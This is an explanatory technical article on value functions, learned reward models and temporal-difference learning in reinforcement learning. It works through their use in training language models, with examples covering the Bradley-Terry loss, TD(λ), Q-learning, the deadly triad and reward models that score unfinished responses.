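# Learned Reward Models and Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning

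## Reward, return and value, and how they apply to text generation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn as much reward as possible. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and the rewards together define the task. A value function predicts how much more reward the agent will receive from a given situation. A neural network can compute either one. In the training of large language models, a reward model scores finished responses. It usually learns to do this from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. A value model estimates the final score when the response is only partly written. Both models take in text and output a number, often with the same architecture, so they are easy to confuse.

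### States, actions, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

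Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off at or above it. The transition probabilities, which the thermostat can't control, describe how fast the room warms or cools.

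The return is the sum of rewards from some point onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. If three steps bring rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the return from the first step is 0.81 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 with $\gamma = 1$. A task that ends can use $\gamma = 1$, but one that never ends generally needs $\gamma < 1$ because otherwise the return can grow without limit.

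### Value functions and the Bellman equation

Chance enters both through the policy and through the environment, so the same state can lead to different returns. The value function is the average over those possibilities, and the action value is the same average with the next action held fixed:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

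In $Q$, the agent takes action $a$ however unlikely the policy makes it, and follows the policy from then on. Averaging $Q$ over the policy's own action probabilities gives back $V$. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Advantages therefore average to zero in every state. A positive advantage means that an action is better than the policy's average from that state, but the action can still be very bad. In a nearly hopeless state, an action that fails 99 times in 100 can have a positive advantage. For the best possible policy, the value functions are written $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

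The superscript $\pi$ matters because the same state can have different values under different policies, even when the reward function is the same. In the thermostat example, a room at 65°F earns a reward of 0. Its value is high under the policy that heats below 70°F, since the room soon reaches the rewarded band and continues to earn rewards. Under a policy that never turns the heater on, the room only gets colder and the value is 0.

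The recursion for the return carries over to values, and the result is the Bellman equation. In words: the value of a state is the reward expected from the next action plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the states they might lead to. In symbols:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

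The expression in square brackets is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The equation relates each state's value to the values of its successors, so a mismatch between estimates can reveal an error before the episode ends. Temporal-difference learning works by correcting these mismatches.

### Text generation in these terms

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prefix, which consists of the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary of about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The policy is the language model itself, since it gives a probability to every possible next token.

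The transition is deterministic, since the new state is the old prefix with the chosen token added to the end. Generation stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or, in the formulation of *Hista and Numca* (2026), when the response reaches its maximum length. Every reward is zero except the last, which equals the score $R(x,y)$ of the whole response $y$.

The discount factor is 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* justifies this by noting that a response is a finite episode, and Lambert by noting that training optimises the completed response rather than the individual tokens. A smaller discount factor would also favour short answers regardless of their quality, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 that lies 500 tokens ahead is worth about 0.007 now.

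Under these assumptions the return from every prefix of a given response is one and the same number, the final score, as Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, notes. The value of a prefix is then simply the expected final score:

$$V^\pi(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(x,y) \mid x, y_{<t}\big]$$

The expectation is over all the ways the policy might finish the response. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, $V$ is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

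The Bellman equation shrinks accordingly. For any token that does not end the response, the reward is zero and the next state is certain, so $Q$ of a token is the value of the prefix with that token added, and $V$ of a prefix is the average of those values, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. The advantage becomes the change in value that the token brings about:

$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

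At the last token, the actual score replaces $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$. The changes in value from one token to the next therefore sum, over a whole response, to the final score minus the value of the prompt alone.

*CPGD* (2025), a paper on a training algorithm, describes both this token-level formulation and a response-level one, in which the whole response is a single action and the episode ends after one step. Prefixes are not states in the response-level formulation, so they have no values. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call it an "interesting contradiction" that in practice developers learn the reward as if a response were a single action, but then train the value function and the policy per token.

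In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), some reward usually comes before the end of the text, because developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, typically its own state before this stage of training. In Rafailov and colleagues' version, the reward for each token includes an extra term, $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is strongly negative when the token is improbable under the reference model. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. A value model trained on these rewards predicts the final score plus the penalties still to come, so "expected final score" describes only part of its prediction.

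### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

A short program can compute $R(x,y)$ for a sum with a known answer, but not for most of what people ask a chatbot, so developers train a reward model, $r_\phi(x,y)$, to do the scoring instead. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert describes the usual construction as a language model with a small linear layer on top. The layer converts the network's internal representation at the last token into one number.

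The training data consist of comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ allows the scores $r_i$ to be any real numbers, and dividing through by $e^{r_i}$ gives

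$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_j - r_i}}$$

This is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, at the point where $z$ is the lead of $i$ over $j$.

Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. This amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient update pushes its score up and the other response's score down.

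This formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding the same amount to every score for that prompt doesn't change the loss, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone. Equivalent reward functions imply the same preference probabilities. They also have the same optimal policy in the usual RLHF problem, where the policy maximises reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

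So a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the model answered the first prompt better, unless something other than the loss has fixed the zero point. Developers sometimes shift the scores so that they average zero on each prompt. Adding a prompt-dependent constant $f(x)$ to every final score adds $f(x)$ to the value of every prefix of that prompt and leaves the advantages unchanged. The absolute level of a value is therefore as arbitrary as that of the reward, and we can't read it as a probability of success, as we could if the final score were 0 or 1.

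Reasoning tasks have reward models of their own. An outcome reward model learns from labels on whole responses, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It needs no pairs. With $z$ for the label and $p$ for the predicted probability of a correct answer, the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$-\big[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big]$$

In both the original design and the one Lambert treats as standard, the network makes this prediction at every token, so it is in effect already scoring unfinished responses. Developers give every token the label of the whole response. Some later work uses the term more broadly, for any model that learns to predict whether a response is correct.

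A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Its loss is the same cross-entropy, summed over steps. Each step has its own label, and the prediction for it depends on the prompt and the preceding steps. Many data sets use three labels, −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one. Lambert cautions that such a label records whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on track to a correct answer. For example, a true but useless line of algebra can be labeled 1. Other process reward models use labels based on how sampled continuations end, so they learn something much closer to a value.

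### What depends on the policy

Reward defines the task, and a given response keeps the same reward when the policy changes. Value depends on both the reward function and the policy, so changing either can change it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows both in its notation for value, $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$, with the policy as the superscript and the reward function as the subscript.

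In text generation, the continuation policy is the policy that writes the rest of a response after a given prefix. Nikulkov states that the expected final score depends on both the prefix and this policy, so it does not measure the prefix's intrinsic quality. Reinforcement learning changes the continuation policy, so the correct values shift with every update. The value model therefore has to be trained along with the policy, while the reward model can stay frozen throughout. Lambert makes a similar distinction between outcome reward models and value functions, because the labels for an outcome reward model are fixed in advance, while the targets for a value function come from responses that the current policy has just written.

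Two facts about practice blur this picture a little. A learned reward model is accurate mainly on the kind of response it saw in training, so a change of policy can make its scores worse. Its score for any particular response still does not move. The penalty term is a more awkward case. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the standard combined reward as

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

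where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, so this total does depend on the policy. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by bookkeeping: they count only the reference model's term as reward and put the policy's own probabilities into a separate bonus for randomness.

### An example with two branches

Suppose a language model is solving a math problem, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model's first step is sound with probability 0.6, and from there it reaches the correct answer 90% of the time. The first step is flawed with probability 0.4, and from there the model reaches the correct answer only 20% of the time. Each step contains many tokens, but the formulas stay the same if we treat it as a single action.

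The action values are the success rates, 0.9 and 0.2. The Bellman equation gives the value at the start:

$$V = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

The sound step has an advantage of $0.9 - 0.62 = +0.28$ and the flawed one an advantage of $0.2 - 0.62 = -0.42$. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, the two advantages sum to zero. In a run that opens with the sound step and ends correctly, the value rises from 0.62 to 0.9, and the final score is 1. The gains of 0.28 and 0.10 add up to 0.38, the difference between the starting value and the score.

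Suppose a stronger model continues from the same two opening steps, each as likely as before. It succeeds 95% of the time after the sound step. After the flawed step, it still succeeds 70% of the time because it often corrects the mistake.

| | Original model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Action value of the sound step | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Action value of the flawed step | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Value at the start | 0.62 | 0.85 |
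| Advantage of the sound step | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Advantage of the flawed step | −0.42 | −0.15 |

The rewards are the same in both columns, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The flawed step also contains the same mistake, so a process reward model that judges correctness should give it the same label in both. But the value of the prefix containing that step more than triples when the stronger model continues it, to 0.70, which is higher than the value of an empty response under the original model (0.62).

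The value at the start also depends on how often the model opens with the sound step. If training taught the original model to do so 90% of the time and left its later work unchanged, the action values would stay at 0.9 and 0.2, since they depend only on what happens after the step. The value at the start would rise to 0.83. The sound step's advantage would fall from +0.28 to +0.07, because the model would already take that step most of the time.

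Averaging $Q$ into a value works here only on the probability scale. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) also bases $Q$ on the chance of reaching the correct answer, but its formula then converts that chance to log-odds, so 0.9 becomes about 2.2 and 0.2 becomes about −1.4. Averaging these with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and converting back gives 0.68, but the true value is 0.62. Log-odds scores rank the steps correctly, but they have to be converted back to probabilities before they are averaged into a value.

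## How temporal-difference learning estimates a value function

The two-branch example started from known success rates. For a real language model, those rates are unknown and nobody can average over every possible continuation, so a learning algorithm has to estimate values from episodes the policy has produced. Monte Carlo learning waits for an episode to end, then compares each prediction with the return that followed it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead compares each prediction with the next one.

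*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduced TD methods as a general class and proved the first results about them, though Sutton traces the idea to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. In one of his examples, a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and a 75% chance on Tuesday. A TD method raises its predictions for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in, while a conventional method waits until Saturday and then raises or lowers them depending on whether it rains.

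### The two update rules

Let $V(s)$ be the current estimate of a state's value. In the simplest case it is an entry in a table with one row per state. The step size $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one update moves the estimate. After an episode ends, Monte Carlo learning makes this change for each state the agent visited:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

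The simplest TD method, TD(0), replaces the return $G_t$ with the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The TD(0) rule moves the estimate toward a target, and the bracketed term in the rule is the TD error, $\delta_t$. The target is a one-sample version of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so if the estimates equal the true values, the TD error averages zero in every state. Using one estimate in the target for another is called bootstrapping, and it lets the algorithm update after every step, even in a task that never ends.

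Successive predictions can agree with each other and still be wrong. In a game with a single result at the end and no discounting, a function that gives every position the same value has no TD errors until the last move. TD learning can correct such a function because the value after the end of an episode is zero by definition, so the last target is the actual final reward. As Sutton recounts, Samuel's program never adjusted its evaluation of the last position to match a win or a loss, and Samuel pointed out that many useless evaluation functions would satisfy its learning rule.

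### One update worked through

Suppose that the start of an episode has an estimated value of 0.5 and the next state an estimated value of 0.9. The step size is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The agent moves from the start to the next state, receives no reward, and then fails, so the final score is 0. The two methods change the estimate for the start as follows:

$$\text{Monte Carlo: } 0.5 + 0.1\,(0 - 0.5) = 0.45$$

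$$\text{TD(0): } 0.5 + 0.1\,(0 + 0.9 - 0.5) = 0.54$$

The same failed episode lowers the Monte Carlo estimate for the starting state and raises the TD estimate. Monte Carlo learning updates the estimate toward the episode's final outcome, which was a failure. TD learning updates it toward the next state's estimated success rate, which was 90% when the agent arrived there. The failure also lowers the next state's own estimate from 0.9 to 0.81, and later episodes that go from the start through that state will use the lower figure to update the start's estimate.

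Which of the two changes is better depends on where the 0.9 came from. If it was estimated from hundreds of earlier episodes, a failure is expected one time in ten and is weak evidence about the start's value. If it is an arbitrary initial value, TD learning has moved the start's value toward a guess, while Monte Carlo learning has moved it toward a real outcome.

Sutton gives the example of a game player who reaches a new position, moves from there to a position that has led to a loss 90% of the time, and then wins anyway. Monte Carlo learning associates the new position with winning, while TD learning rates it as bad because the next position is rated as bad. TD's rating is correct if the next position's rating is correct. Sutton notes that TD would be wrong if the bad position always led to a win when reached from the new one. The process would then not be Markov, because the state description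 would leave out how the player got there, which affects the outcome.

The two-branch example illustrates this trade-off. At the start of the original model's solution, the Monte Carlo target is the final score, 0 or 1, which is unbiased, with a mean of 0.62 and a variance of $0.62 \times 0.38 = 0.236$. The TD target is the value of the branch the model takes, 0.9 with probability 0.6 or 0.2 with probability 0.4. It has the same mean but half the variance, 0.118, because it excludes the randomness in the rest of the solution. However, the TD target inherits any bias in the estimates it uses. If the estimate for the sound step were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the TD target would average 0.50, and the estimate for the start would move toward 0.50 until the sound step's estimate improved.

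### From one step to many: n-step targets and TD(λ)

Nothing forces a choice between looking one step ahead and waiting for the end. An n-step target adds up $n$ actual rewards and then bootstraps:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

The n-step target is the TD(0) target when $n = 1$ and the Monte Carlo return when $n$ reaches the end of the episode. In text generation with a single score at the end, the n-step target for a prefix is the estimated value of the prefix that is $n$ tokens longer.

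TD(λ) averages the targets for all $n$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each extra step. For an episode that ends at time $T$ the target is

$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{T-t-1} G_t$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step target remains, hence the name TD(0), and at $\lambda = 1$ only the full return remains. In the worked example, the target for the start is $(1-\lambda) \times 0.9 + \lambda \times 0$, and the updated estimate is 0.54 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.495 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.45 at $\lambda = 1$. A higher $\lambda$ makes the target depend less on estimates that may be wrong, but adds more noise from the rest of the episode.

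The same target has a second form that is easier to compute. If the estimates stay fixed during the episode, the gap between the target and the current estimate is a weighted sum of TD errors:

$$G_t^\lambda - V(s_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

The worked example has two TD errors, $+0.4$ on reaching the promising state and $-0.9$ on failing. TD(0) updates the starting state's value using only the $+0.4$, while Monte Carlo learning uses the sum, $-0.5$. Generalized advantage estimation, a standard tool in language-model training, applies the same weights to TD errors to estimate advantages.

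This form also allows the algorithm to work forward in time. When a TD error appears, the algorithm immediately applies it to all the earlier states, scaled down by another factor of $\gamma\lambda$ for each step back. To do this, it only has to keep a running total, which it multiplies by $\gamma\lambda$ at each step before adding the newest state. Sutton proved that with $\lambda = 1$ and predictions linear in the weights, this procedure makes the same total weight change per episode as conventional supervised learning on the final outcomes. It also spreads the arithmetic over the episode and does not have to store every past prediction.

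Besides introducing bias, a low $\lambda$ can slow learning. With a table of values, TD(0) moves information back only one state per pass. If a 1,000-token response ends in an unexpected success, the first pass changes only the estimate for the last prefix, and the estimate for the first prefix doesn't change until the 1,000th pass. Updating the states in reverse order removes this delay, as Sutton notes, but then the updates can't begin until the episode ends.

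### Sutton's random walk

Sutton compared settings of $\lambda$ on a simple random walk. Seven states, A to G, lie in a row. Every walk starts at D, the middle state, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, where the outcome is 0, or G, where the outcome is 1. The value of a state is therefore the probability that a walk from that state ends at G. The true values for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

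Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and tried seven settings of $\lambda$: 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. He measured error as the root mean square difference between the learned and true values, averaged over the training sets.

In one experiment, he presented each training set repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing. The error was lowest at $\lambda = 0$ and highest at $\lambda = 1$, the supervised method. The journal later replaced the plot of these results in an *Erratum*. The new plot's error axis runs only from 0.19 to 0.25, so the best and worst settings differ by at most about 0.06. The standard error is about 0.01, and the caption still describes the supervised method's disadvantage as highly significant. TD's advantage here is real but modest, since even the best setting had an error of about 0.19 or more on values between 0 and 1.

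In the other experiment, each method went through each training set only once, started with every estimate at 0.5, and updated its estimates after each walk. Sutton tried a range of step sizes and compared the settings of $\lambda$, each at its best step size. Supervised learning again performed worst. The best $\lambda$ was now about 0.3, because TD(0) is slow to pass information back when it processes each walk only once.

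Supervised learning fits the recorded outcomes as closely as any method can, but it does worse in the first of these comparisons because the closest fit to ten outcomes isn't necessarily the best prediction of the next walk. A walk from D lasts nine steps on average, so a training set contains only 10 outcomes but about 90 moves between states, and TD learning uses the moves. Sutton proved that TD(0), when trained repeatedly on the same set, converges to the values that would be exactly right if the observed frequencies of moves and outcomes were the true probabilities. In his game example, if 10% of the recorded games that passed through the bad position were wins, the new position gets a value of 10%, even though the only game that passed through it was a win.

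### When TD needs less data

The random walk suits TD unusually well because all the walks pass through the same few states. Cheikhi and Russo worked out how much TD's advantage depends on this sharing in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023). They analysed a fixed batch of independent episodes from a process with finitely many states, with a separate estimate for each state.

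The paper's main example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Each visitor sees one version at random, some click through to a common checkout page, and some of those buy. Monte Carlo learning estimates a version's value as the fraction of its visitors who bought. TD learning multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it estimates from the visitors of all 100 versions.

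Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click, and 10% of those who click buy. Monte Carlo learning estimates each version's value from about five sales. TD learning uses about 50 clicks per version and 5,000 visits to the checkout page across all versions.

Cheikhi and Russo's theorem gives the exact gain in the limit of large samples. For a state $s$ and a later state $s'$, let $C(s,s')$ be the share of visits to $s'$ that come after a visit to $s$. Then average $C(s,s')$ over the later states, including $s$ itself. The weight of each $s'$ is proportional to the expected number of visits to it from $s$ times the variance of the one-step target there. The result, $C(s)$, is the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors:

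$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V_{\text{TD}}(s) - V(s))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s) - V(s))^2\big]} = C(s)$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes. In the shop example, the web page has a weight of $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.1^2 = 0.000475$ and a share of 1. The checkout page has a weight of $0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.0045$ and a share of 1/100, since only one visit in a hundred comes from any one version. The weighted average is about 0.10, so TD's mean squared error is about a tenth of Monte Carlo's. The ratio can't fall as low as a hundredth because TD still has to estimate each version's click rate from that version's own visitors.

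If episodes from different starting states never meet before the end, $C(s) = 1$ and TD has no advantage. Cheikhi and Russo checked this in simulations of 20-step episodes whose separate tracks merged at a chosen step. TD's advantage was smaller when the tracks merged later, and the two methods gave identical estimates when the tracks didn't merge before the end.

TD's accuracy gain over Monte Carlo can be larger for differences between values, such as advantages, than for single values. In simulated episodes of 120 steps through layers of five states, TD's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the value of a single state, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two. Once two episodes reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. Monte Carlo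 estimates the difference from two complete returns, which both get noisier as episodes get longer.

The theorem implies that TD has no data advantage over Monte Carlo learning in text generation if the values are stored in a table of prefixes. Cheikhi and Russo note that if the shop's state recorded which version the visitor came from as well as the checkout page, no data would be shared and TD would do no better than Monte Carlo. A prefix is this kind of state because it contains every earlier token. Two different prefixes of the same length can never grow into the same longer prefix, so every visit to a longer prefix comes after a visit to the shorter one it extends, and $C(s) = 1$ throughout the table. TD can therefore save data in a language model only if the network gives similar internal representations to different prefixes that are in similar positions, such as two derivations that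 arrive at the same equation. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance discarding history in this way against accuracy.

When enough runs pass through the same states, TD can predict events that are almost absent from the data. Suppose success requires 20 steps in a row, each with a probability of one half. A complete run succeeds about once in a million attempts, so Monte Carlo learning needs millions of runs. But a few hundred short runs from each stage are enough to estimate every one-step probability, and TD chains these estimates together. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for least-squares TD, which solves for all the values at once. In the problems they study, the amount of data needed for a given relative accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of states $n$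 for Monte Carlo learning, but grows no faster than $n^3$ for TD.

Their theorem assumes that the starting points cover all the states fairly evenly and that reasonably likely moves connect the states. When Cheng and Weare instead drew starting points from the states the process usually occupies, TD's error also grew exponentially, and with 80 states it usually failed to produce an estimate.

### Why TD is not ordinary gradient descent

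A table is impossible for prefixes, so a neural network with weights $w$ computes the estimate $V_w(s)$. Training usually means defining a loss and moving the weights down its gradient. The natural loss here is half the squared TD error, $\tfrac12\delta_t^2$. But the weights affect it in two places, the current estimate and the target, and the TD update follows the gradient through only the current estimate:

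$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t)\,\big]\,\nabla_w V_w(s_t)$$

This is a semi-gradient method. Implementations apply a stop-gradient operation to the target so that it counts as a constant, and TD losses for language models also use this operation.

The full gradient would contain a further term, $-\gamma\nabla_w V_w(s_{t+1})$, that moves the target toward the current estimate. In the worked example, with separate entries for the two states, using the full gradient would raise the value of the start from 0.5 to 0.54 and also lower the value of the next state from 0.9 to 0.86. The next state's value would fall only because an earlier, less informed prediction was lower, before the agent had seen anything happen after that state.

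In the two-branch example, minimising the average squared TD error gives the sound branch a value of 0.76 and the flawed branch 0.41, and more data does not correct this. The true values are 0.9 and 0.2. The loss treats every change in value as an error, even when the change reflects new information, so minimising it pulls the two branches' values together. The semi-gradient update is stable at the true values.

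Semi-gradient steps don't necessarily reduce any fixed loss, so the usual guarantees for gradient descent don't apply. Sutton proved that TD(0) converges on average to the true values when the estimate is linear in the weights, the state features are linearly independent, the step size is small enough, and the data come from the process being evaluated. When the network can't represent the true values exactly, TD can settle on a worse approximation than Monte Carlo learning would eventually reach. For linear estimates in tasks that never end, TD's mean squared error can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest achievable, a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

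### Q-learning and data from another policy

So far the algorithm has estimated the values of the same policy that produced the episodes. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the values of the best possible policy instead. It stores a value for each action in each state, and its target assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest estimate next, whatever the agent actually does:

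$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

In the two-branch example, Q-learning would value the start at 0.9 or more, since the best policy would always take the sound step, which has a value of 0.9. With a table of values and suitably shrinking step sizes, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

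Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data generated by another. Monte Carlo learning can do this by weighting each return by how likely the policy of interest was to take the same actions, relative to the policy that generated the data. Each weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each remaining action, so it can become extreme. If the policy of interest is 10% more likely to choose each of 100 tokens, the response gets a weight of about 13,800. Q-learning doesn't need these weights, because its target doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next.

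### When the estimates diverge

Off-policy data can make TD estimates grow without limit when the algorithm also bootstraps and uses function approximation, so that states share weights. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The value estimates are $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second, where $w$ is a single shared weight. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct value of $w$ is 0.

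Suppose $w = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and the algorithm updates only the first state. The target is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and the estimate is 1, so $w$ rises to 1.08. This also raises the second state's estimate, which raises the next target. Each update increases $w$ by 8%, so after 100 updates it is about 2,200.

Taking away any one of the three ingredients stops the growth:

- With a Monte Carlo target, which is always zero here, $w$ shrinks toward zero.
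- With a separate entry for each state, raising the first estimate leaves the second alone, so the target stays put.
- With on-policy data, the algorithm updates the second state several times for each update of the first, and those updates pull $w$ back down.

The value model in RLHF is usually trained on data that is close to on-policy, but training it on stored responses from other models makes the training off-policy.

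Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested how often this happens in practice. They trained variants of the deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a store of past experience, on 57 Atari games. They ran 336 settings three times on each game, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value, so they counted any larger estimate as a sign of instability.

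With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs exceeded that threshold, but no run in the whole experiment diverged without limit. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues found fewer unstable runs with longer n-step targets, which bootstrap less. They also found that larger networks were less stable, although they had expected the opposite because a larger network can treat states more separately.

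The most stable variants computed their targets with a target network, a copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally, so that an update can't immediately move its own target. In the two-state example, this only slows the divergence. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking The Deadly Triad With A Target Network*, changed how the copy follows the original and added a penalty on large weights. They proved that these changes make several otherwise divergent algorithms converge, although the penalty shifts the solution they converge to.

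## Training a reward model to score unfinished responses

In most RLHF systems, a separate value model estimates how a partly written response will turn out. A reward model could in principle make this estimate itself, because it computes an output at every token, but developers use only the last one. In a standard reward model, the earlier outputs are close to noise.

### Why the earlier outputs are close to noise

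The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the reward model's outputs at the last tokens of two finished responses, so training doesn't correct its outputs at earlier tokens. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained this way may give a partial response any score. In their example, the model outputs 0 at every token except the last, where it outputs the correct final score. Such a model can fit the preference data as well as any other, but its scores for partial responses contain no information.

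Real networks compute all these outputs with the same weights, so the earlier outputs might have been useful anyway. Nikulkov tested this by comparing the outputs at the middle tokens of two responses and counting how often the preferred response had the higher output. Guessing would give 50%. Standard reward models with up to 8 billion parameters scored between 48% and 52%, and two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored 60%. At the last token, the same models scored 84% to 94%.

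The problem also occurs outside preference data. In *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to sort medical abstracts into 23 categories, using only its prediction at the last token. It was right 80.6% of the time on whole abstracts but 16.7% of the time after four tokens, close to the 16.0% achieved by always guessing the most common category. A model trained at every token reached 33.7% after four tokens, so those tokens do carry some information about the category.

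Adding an end-of-sequence token to a partial response makes the reward model score it as if it were complete, so half of an excellent proof gets a low score. That score is the reward for stopping there, not a value, which would predict the reward for the finished response.

### The expected final score as the target

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), trains the output at every token to predict the output at the last one. If $y_{\le k}$ stands for the response up to token $k$, the target is

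$$r(x, y_{\le k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le k}\big]$$

This is the value of the prefix, except that the model's own final score replaces the unobserved true reward. The continuation policy is the mixture of writers that produced the training responses.

Causal masking lets language models, and the reward models built from them, represent this target. With the mask, the computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it, so the output at token $k$ depends on exactly the text that the expectation is conditioned on. The score for a prefix is therefore the same whether or not the rest of the response exists, and one pass through a finished response yields a score for every prefix. Without the mask, an output in the middle could use the ending instead of predicting it.

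Subtracting the previous token's output from each token's output gives that token's contribution to the final score, which is its estimated advantage. Nikulkov sets the score of an empty response to 0, so the first token's contribution also includes the expected score for the prompt.

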